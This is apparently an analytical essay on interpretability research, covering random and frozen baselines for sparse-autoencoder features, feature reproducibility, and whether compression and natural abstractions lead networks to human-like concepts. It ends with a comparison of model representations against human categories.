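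The chess result may differ because of the data. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare and closely tied to its meaning, so detecting the token already looks like detecting a concept. A knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, is a relation between several positions on the board, and no single move in the record always indicates it. A dictionary is therefore much less able to find such a concept in a random network.

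Sam Marks described a similar test in the comments on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online dialogue between Ryan Greenblatt, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023). When the 70-million-parameter Pythia model had random weights, the most interesting entries responded to single tokens. Most of the rest were active on more than 10 percent of tokens, in no obvious pattern. When Marks and two collaborators kept the trained embeddings, the best entries responded to a few related words, such as "make," "makes" and "making."

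Greenblatt added a qualification about the one-layer model in the same comments, recalling that one automated score was similar for trained and random weights, perhaps because of single-token features, and that the trained model did better once those were excluded. The studies are therefore easier to reconcile than their headlines suggest. Random networks can produce many single-token features, and how well they compare with trained networks depends on the size of the model, the data and how heavily the score counts single-token features.

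### Dictionaries with random parts

Experiments on random networks test whether interpretable features require a trained model. In a related experiment, Korznikov and colleagues tested whether an autoencoder's dictionary can score well without learning its own features. They used a trained language model and fixed parts of the dictionary at random values.

The "frozen decoder" version fixed the entries' directions at random and trained only the encoder, which determines when each entry activates. The "frozen encoder" version fixed the weights that detect each entry's pattern at random values and trained only the activation thresholds and the directions. The "soft-frozen decoder" version trained the directions too, but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above.

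The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active entries per token. Probing means classifying a text, for example by topic or sentiment, from a single entry. Editing measures whether changing a dictionary's entries can change one fact about a subject without changing others.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
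| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen dictionary also scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these scores are not enough to show that a dictionary has learned meaningful features. They also compared the images that activated trained and completely random dictionaries on CLIP, and did not always find a clear difference.

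But the baselines learned more than their names suggest, because each direction could rotate up to 37 degrees from its start while keeping the minimum cosine of 0.8. That is enough to give it a cosine of 0.6 with a new direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activity typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the researchers raised the minimum to 0.95, the directions could rotate much less, and the share of variance the dictionary explained fell to 0.69. The probing and editing scores fell only slightly, to 0.64 and 0.68.

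Training could also change the soft-frozen dictionary's entire encoder, which determines the text that activates each entry, so its high interpretability score is not very surprising. The frozen encoder is a stricter test, and only about 30 percent of its entries scored above 0.7. For the frozen decoder in the table, the researchers drew random directions to match the covariance of Gemma's real activity, which improved its result. With directions drawn uniformly, it explained 0.43 of the variance instead of 0.57.

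Across three model layers and two types of dictionary, trained dictionaries also explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons. They did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison used only three training runs per dictionary, so a real difference could have failed to reach significance.

The editing scores also need their own baseline. Each score averages success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving others alone, so an edit that does nothing would get 0 for the first and 1 for the second, or about 0.5 overall. On one layer of Llama-3-8B, a trained dictionary scored 0.527 and a frozen one scored 0.485, though the frozen one explained none of the variance and classified texts no better than chance. The similar scores probably mean that neither dictionary supported useful edits on this layer.

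### Whether the same features return

If a feature belongs to the network, it should reappear when another dictionary is trained. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with ones trained on 500 million in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They paired the entries one to one twice, once by encoder weights and once by direction. They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings and both cosine similarities were above 0.7.

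For Gemma-2-2B, the share of matching entries rose with the amount of data.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK | Standard design |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Reconstruction and probing scores were often close to their final values with far less data. A dictionary can therefore score well on these tests even though most of its entries would change with more training. In one loosely matched pair, the entry from the dictionary trained on 5 million tokens responded to medical words, while the entry from the dictionary trained on 500 million responded to mathematical notation and code. In a closely matched pair, both entries responded to comparative words such as "larger."

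These percentages may overstate how reproducible the features are. Two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely if the dictionaries had started from different random weights. If they shared starting weights, some of the agreement could come from those weights. Korznikov and colleagues found that many directions stayed close to their random starting points early in training, even after most of the improvement in reconstruction had occurred.

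Ghosh and colleagues also cite Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, who found that dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starts learned substantially different features. They also cite later work by Gleb Gerasimov and others, which found that unstable features tended to fall within groups of directions that did recur, so the unmatched features are not necessarily all noise. Different dictionaries may divide the same region of activity in different ways, much as different tokenizers can divide the same sentence. If so, the region belongs to the network more clearly than any single feature does.

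### The French neuron

Even if a feature is stable, appears only in trained models and responds to one concept, the network may not use that concept. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Nanda cited a neuron that responds to French text as evidence that language models have structure people can understand. The skeptics in the dialogue replied that it might be a neuron that "does something inexplicable, but only in cases where the text is in French."

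Their main reason was that a model can have many neurons that look like French detectors, and these can't all do the same job. Each one probably does something more specific, which the label "French" leaves out. They suggested using the label to predict the neuron's activity, then checking whether the difference between the predicted and actual activity still carried useful information.

For example, suppose half of the tokens in a text are French. A neuron's activity is 0 on the non-French tokens, 2 on half of the French tokens and 6 on the rest. The label "French" predicts 0 for other languages and 4 for French, which accounts for two thirds of the variance. But it predicts 4 for every French token, so it doesn't explain why the activity is sometimes 2 and sometimes 6. That difference could help the model choose the next French word. Disabling the neuron would harm the model's predictions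 of French text whether or not the label captured the neuron's main function.

Nanda largely agreed. The original study had used proceedings of the European Parliament, not a broad sample of text, and had not tried hard to show that the neuron responded only to French. It had also found several French neurons, some of which mattered much more than others. Nanda meant the example only as evidence that the model had more structure than a random one would. The skeptics accepted that but wanted a much higher standard.

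A stricter test replaces part of a network with a program that does only what the explanation describes. The participants estimated that replacing induction heads with a program for strict induction would recover perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the heads' contribution to performance. One head in GPT-2 small mainly makes the model less likely to repeat earlier words. Restricting the head to roughly that behavior recovered 77 percent, but restricting it to a more specific account of how it worked recovered only 30 to 40 percent. The skeptics thought that explaining a large model might require about 99 percent, since the abilities that distinguish it from a weaker model account for only a small part of its performance. Nanda thought that partial explanations could still be useful.

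Lucius Bushnaq, in a comment on the dialogue, gave an example in which a dictionary finds the wrong concepts. A network draws animals using fifty variables, such as size, furriness and tail length. A sparse autoencoder trained on those variables might find dictionary entries for "giraffe" and "elephant," because each animal is a recurring combination of values. A larger dictionary might add "fat giraffe." But the drawing part of the network has no separate concept of a giraffe. It could draw a unicorn if the fifty variables had suitable values, even if its training data contained no unicorns.

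Another commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that sparse dictionaries suit language models better than they suit this imaginary network. A language model handles a huge number of tasks, and only a few are relevant to any one passage. The variables for drawing an animal and those for parsing Latin would rarely be active together, so activity would be sparse even if each task used a compact set of variables. A dictionary of limited size might then store fifty variables for the animals rather than a thousand entries for individual animals, which would leave less room for everything else.

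Both outcomes are possible under the autoencoder's loss, and the balance depends on the size of the dictionary and how often each task occurs. To distinguish them, researchers can combine the proposed variables in a way that never occurred in training, as with the unicorn, and see whether the network produces a sensible result. If it does, the variables are a better description of how the network works than a list of familiar combinations.

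### Controls for a claim about a concept

Each alternative explanation calls for its own comparison.

| Possible source of the concept | Comparison | Result that supports a learned concept |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens or the network's design | Random weights, with the trained embeddings kept | The feature appears only in the trained network |
| The dictionary's flexibility | Dictionaries with frozen encoders or decoders | The trained dictionary wins by more than runs vary |
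| One particular training run | New dictionaries with different random starts | A closely matching entry returns |
| A stored combination or absorbed category | A labeled test set that includes rare and common members | The entry responds to all of them |
| A pattern the network doesn't use | Changes to the feature and to random features | Only the feature changes the output as the concept predicts |

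Korznikov and colleagues recommend training their baselines with the same data and settings as the dictionary under test, and comparing them on every measure used to support the claim. For the models they studied, each dictionary took about 12 hours to train on one graphics processor, so the baselines require only modest extra computing time. They advise against reducing the comparisons to a single pass-or-fail result, since a dictionary can reconstruct activity much better than the baselines without having more useful individual entries.

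The controls also depend on the claim. Comparing a probe on the trained network with one on a random network is enough to show that training made information about French easier to read from the network's activity. Showing that the network has a single French feature also requires checking whether the feature misses some French text and whether it reappears when the dictionary is retrained. Showing that the network computes with that feature requires intervening on it, preferably after predicting which French words will become more likely and not just that the output will change.

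## Whether compression yields the concepts people use

A network can pass every control for a learned concept and still divide the world into different concepts than people do. For example, a drawing network might use fifty variables and have no concept of a giraffe. Such differences would be less likely if training for prediction pushes all learners toward the same concepts.

### The argument from short descriptions

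In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that predicting text well enough requires understanding what the text is about. As Queloz and Beckmann recount it, Sutskever called the patterns of language a "projection of the world onto text," so a very good predictor must capture whatever produced the text. To reliably name the culprit in a detective story, for example, a model has to work out who lied and who had a motive. Sutskever also argued that to compress data really well, "you must extract all the hidden secrets which exist in it."

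The argument holds only when there is a lot of data. Suppose a table of frequent strings takes 100 bits to store and leaves 3 bits to record for each observation, while the law behind the data takes 1,000 bits to state and leaves only 1. For 100 observations, the table needs 400 bits and the law needs 1,100. The totals are equal at 450 observations, and for 10,000 the table needs 30,100 bits while the law needs 11,000.

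Even with unlimited data, the shortest description may not identify causes. If rain and umbrellas go together, then

P(rain) × P(umbrellas | rain) = P(umbrellas) × P(rain | umbrellas)

A code that describes the rain first and then the umbrellas is exactly as long as one that describes them in the opposite order, so code length doesn't show which causes the other. Data on what happens when someone hands out umbrellas on a dry day would show this. Text contains some evidence of this kind, because people write about what they tried and what happened. Training also reduces only the prediction loss, and many different models may reach about the same loss.

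The inference from "compresses well" to "has the concept" is weaker still. A program that makes .zip files compresses text, but nobody thinks it understands the text. Queloz and Beckmann say that such a program finds real patterns, but only in which strings recur. They call compression "promiscuous" because people can shorten the same data with very different structures, as the stenographer and Kepler did. A table of n-grams and a model of the deeper structure of English grammar can both compress text without representing the things it describes. On their view, understanding a subject means having a mental model of how its parts are related, and compression is a by-product of such a model.

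They also use an example from logic, where the operation A ↑ B, which means "not both A and B," is enough to define "and," "or," "not" and the other logical operations. This reduces the list of basic operations to one, but "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B). The usual vocabulary and the one with only ↑ can express the same facts. Which one gives shorter descriptions depends on what people want to say, so there may be no single best set of concepts for a subject.

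Human concepts also have to let experts show that they understand something and let teachers pass it on, which favors a few principles that people can state. A network trained only to predict doesn't have to do either, so Queloz and Beckmann expect it to develop "opaque understanding," which gives accurate predictions but is too complicated to communicate. If they are right, a network could compress as well as Sutskever's argument requires and still not use our concepts.

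### Natural abstractions

The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a reason to expect more agreement than that. *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, from 2021, divides the proposal into three claims:

1. For most physical systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than a full description of the system.
2. These small summaries are the concepts that people use.
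3. A wide variety of other learners will arrive at approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth's standard example is a box of bouncing balls. Small uncertainties about the balls' positions grow with every collision, so after a while nobody can predict where any one ball will be. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay fixed, and they are all that is left to predict with. In general, f(X) is a good summary of a system X if

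P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

for anything Y that is far enough away. A hidden symbol in the Random Hierarchy Model is exactly this kind of summary. Once a learner knows the symbol, knowing which synonym spelled it doesn't help predict the rest of the string.

An early test used a randomly generated network of variables with linear relations between them. Describing how one region of 110 variables depended on a distant region of the same size could have taken 110 numbers, but between 3 and 10 were enough. This supports the first claim for one artificial system, but it can't test the second, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network.

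The other, more general support is Wentworth's argument that something like the first claim must often be true for science to work. A sled's speed could depend on billions of things, but an experimenter who controls about a dozen of them gets the same speed every time.

Several commenters on the 2021 post accepted that good summaries exist but doubted that each subject has only one. One of them described traditional Polynesian navigators, who track how a third island, sometimes an imaginary one, moves relative to the stars during a voyage. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency port. Both groups could describe the same sea, but each found the other's concepts very hard to follow.

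Another commenter pointed out that the best way to compress data depends on what someone wants from it only if some information is lost. If even the ideal summary is too big for a mind to hold, the mind must drop something, and what it drops will depend on its goals. This may be why "tree" seems a better candidate for a shared concept than "justice."

Wentworth replied that learners need not all use the same abstractions. People on a tropical island, for example, may have no concept of snow. The claim is that natural abstractions are discrete, so two people who both have a concept of snow can't have slightly different ones. That would explain how people learn a word from a few examples.

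This reply makes the hypothesis easier to defend but less informative. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two systems that are identical except that one has a color camera and the other a black-and-white one. If only the first learned the concept "blue," few people would count that against the hypothesis, because the second never received the information. But if differences in sensors, tools or goals can explain away every mismatch, the hypothesis is little help in predicting the concepts of an AI that differs from people in all three.

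### Whether models are becoming more alike

The third claim resembles one that researchers have tested on real networks. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, for different tasks, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Pictures and text are both partial records of the same world, so models of each should grow more alike as they improve. The researchers suggest three reasons for this convergence: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one, and deep networks tend to favor simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

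Two networks' activations can't be compared number by number, because each network has its own units. Researchers instead compare which inputs each network represents similarly. One measure, mutual nearest-neighbor overlap, can be computed from 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, researchers list the 10 other pictures that the image network represents most similarly, and the 10 other captions that the language network represents most similarly to that picture's caption. The score is the average share of pictures on the first list whose captions are on the second. Unrelated networks would score about 1 percent.

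A second measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), uses all the similarities. If K_A and K_B are the two networks' tables of similarities between inputs, after subtracting averages, then

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

This is the cosine of the angle between the tables, so a score of 1 means that they are proportional.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks and found that those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another. Language models that predicted text better were also more similar to image networks, including those trained without text. CLIP, which learned from captions, was the most similar to the language models, but became less similar after further training to classify ImageNet pictures.

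*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that such comparisons can favor large models by chance. The CKA of two unrelated layers rises with their width relative to the number of inputs. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs.

To correct for both effects, they shuffled the captions so that each picture was paired with a random one, then repeated the whole comparison, including the choice of the best layers. If τ is the score that only 5 percent of these shuffled comparisons exceed, the corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the raw score s is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.50 with a τ of 0.40 becomes 0.17.

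They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language networks. The correlation with a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA but stayed near 0.85 for neighbor overlap. They conclude that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbors but not on how far apart the inputs are.

However, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction can itself remove a trend. For one family of language models, it turned a positive trend of CKA with model size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). They could predict this drop from the features of each model alone, so it gives little evidence about how similar the models are. When they chose the layer in advance instead of taking the best match, the corrected trend kept its direction. It is therefore still unclear whether networks are converging on the same distances.

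The neighbor results also depend on the scale of comparison. According to Shi and colleagues, Koepke and others reported in 2026 that the overlap collapses on larger test sets. But the 10 nearest pictures are the closest 1 percent of a set of 1,000 and the closest 0.01 percent of a set of 100,000, so the larger set tests a much finer distinction. Overlap stayed nearly stable when Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbors along with the number of pictures.

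*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also reports agreement on global structure, using minimum spanning trees, the shortest sets of links that connect all the inputs. Shi and colleagues found that about 88 percent of the links shared by two networks' trees joined an input to its nearest neighbor, so this measure mostly repeats the evidence from neighbors.

Some of the similarity doesn't come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. It attributes much of the similarity between trained models to their shared design and to the statistics of language. This is a serious problem for comparisons between language models, because they receive the same words. It is less of a problem when comparing an image network's response to pictures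 with a language network's response to captions, because networks with random weights would then have no common input to pass along.

Researchers also disagree about what it would mean for networks' representations to agree. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says the evidence for convergence is overwhelming but there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts the alignment but rejects the Platonic interpretation, partly because a statistical model of reality isn't itself a representation that other representations could approach. A simpler possibility is that networks agree because people took the photographs and wrote the captions, so both kinds of data record what people notice.

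### Comparing models with human categories

If compression yields the concepts people use, models should at least group things as people do. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with data from three psychology studies of the 1970s. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, with people's ratings of how typical each item is of its category. People rate an orange, for instance, as a much more typical fruit than a squash.

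The researchers grouped the embeddings of these items from more than 40 language models into as many clusters as there were human categories. They measured agreement with the human categories by adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance and 1 for identical groupings. At the best layer, models averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters that was trained to fill in hidden words, reached 0.60, which matched or exceeded the scores of models a hundred times its size. Word2vec embeddings did about as well as those of many modern models, so co-occurrence statistics alone seem to be enough for much of this agreement.

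The figures for the models' input embeddings are less certain. The main text of the version available in August 2026 gives an average of about 0.45, but no score in the appendix table, which leaves out word2vec, is as high as 0.3. Some of the table's entries are negative for a measure that can't be, so its columns may be mislabeled. The claim that models do better than chance doesn't depend on which figure is right.

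A harder test was whether typical members of a category, such as "robin" for "bird", were closer to the category name than less typical members were. The correlation between closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.15 for the input embeddings of most models that generate text, compared with 0.25 to 0.38 for BERT-large and 0.35 to 0.44 for word2vec. Input embeddings are a poor test of recent models, because their tokenizers split many of these words into pieces that the next few layers combine. But the correlations were usually no higher at the layer that best matched human categories.

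To compare compression, Shani and colleagues scored each grouping by

L = [log₂ N − average of log₂(cluster size)] + average squared distance from the cluster's center

where N is the number of items and both averages are over items. The bracket is the number of bits that an item's cluster conveys about which item it is. The last term measures how much the items in a cluster differ. A lower total means a better trade-off between the two.

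Suppose a model places robin, sparrow, penguin and trout along a line at 1, 2, 5 and 6, perhaps because penguins and trout both appear in texts about water. Grouping robin with sparrow and penguin with trout gives L = 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. Grouping the three birds together and leaving the trout on its own, as people do, gives L = 0.81 + 2.17 = 2.98.

Every model's clusters scored better than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress more aggressively, while people keep distinctions that help them reason flexibly. The example suggests another explanation, which is that the clustering method picks groups with small squared distances, and the score improves as those distances shrink in the model's own embeddings. Human categories would almost have to score worse, even if people compressed just as aggressively in a space of their own. A fairer comparison would also score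 both groupings in a space built from people's judgments of similarity.

L also differs from code length because it measures how compact a model's word clusters are rather than how well the model predicts text. It therefore bears only indirectly on Sutskever's argument. Across 13 models, L did not correlate significantly with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (r = −0.20).

### Good predictions without human concepts

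Freiesleben argues that a network can predict well without learning the concepts people use. A network could correctly distinguish sweaters from shoes by their overall shape, by details people also notice (such as laces), by fabric textures people ignore, or by backgrounds that happen to differ in the training pictures.

Networks can often reuse what they learned on one task for another, so they can't be relying only on coincidences in one dataset. But changes to a picture that people can't see can make a network classify a panda as a gibbon. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues attributed such errors to patterns that predict the right answer on new pictures, although people don't use them. Freiesleben concludes that networks learn a mixture of human and non-human concepts, and suspects that more of the useful ones are non-human.

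A defender of natural abstractions could reply that a pattern can't carry information very far if noise too small to see destroys it. Classifying single photographs doesn't require a network to predict anything at a distance, so this task may reward patterns that other tasks would not. The reply would fail if networks trained on more varied tasks still relied on the same fragile patterns.

Networks can also differ internally when their outputs are identical. In a network with two linear layers, one can multiply the first layer's output by any invertible matrix A and undo the change in the second:

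W₂W₁x = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)x

The predictions are the same, but A can stretch the distances between inputs inside the network. Shi and colleagues proved that in a linear autoencoder, the training procedure determines whether these distances match from one training run to the next.

Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley gave a more vivid example in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025). They started with small networks from Picbreeder, a website where users bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. Each network draws a single picture, such as a skull, by turning each pixel's coordinates into a color. The researchers then used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures.

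The outputs were nearly identical, but changing one weight in the bred skull network could open the mouth or close an eye, while changes to the trained network distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to its parts. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it stores one regularity in several unconnected pieces, and entangled, because it mixes things that should vary separately. They suspect that large models have the same problem, which would make it harder for those models to generalize and keep learning.

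The comparison shows that the right output doesn't guarantee sensible parts, but it is weak evidence about large models. The trained network was given one skull with one expression, so its loss didn't reward treating the mouth as a part. The bred network descended from many earlier pictures. If Huh and colleagues' argument about multiple tasks is right, training on thousands of skulls with different expressions would remove much of the difference. If the trained networks remained fractured, that would be evidence against the argument.

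### Experiments that could separate these views

Sutskever's argument implies that better text prediction should bring a model's concepts closer to ours, at least where our concepts reflect the causes of the text. On Queloz and Beckmann's account, prediction could keep improving while the match with human concepts stalls. Shani and colleagues found that larger models matched human categories better in Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, but not in English. Perhaps small models see too little text in the first four languages. The pattern suggests that agreement improves until a model has seen enough data and then levels off. Comparing typicality with each model's code length as well as its size would be a more direct test.

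People's concepts may be simple partly because people have to teach them. If so, a network that must pass on what it has learned to another network in a short message should develop more human-like concepts than an equally accurate network trained alone. Neither Sutskever's argument nor the Platonic hypothesis predicts a difference.

Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis requires a world whose summaries researchers already know, and the artificial grammars come close to providing one. Convolutional networks, transformers and data2vec all learned to represent the grammars' hidden symbols, despite their different designs and training tasks. This supports the idea that different learners converge on the same summaries when researchers have built good ones into the data. A harder test would give learners different sensors and goals in the same simulated physical world and check whether they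 still found the same summaries.

One can test whether a network's representation of a concept is fractured by changing the proposed concept inside the network and seeing whether everything that depends on it changes together. The experiments on antonyms in Claude did this for a few words in three languages, and the results mostly supported shared concepts. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) calls for more work of this kind, because similarity scores alone can't show what a representation is about or how a model uses it.
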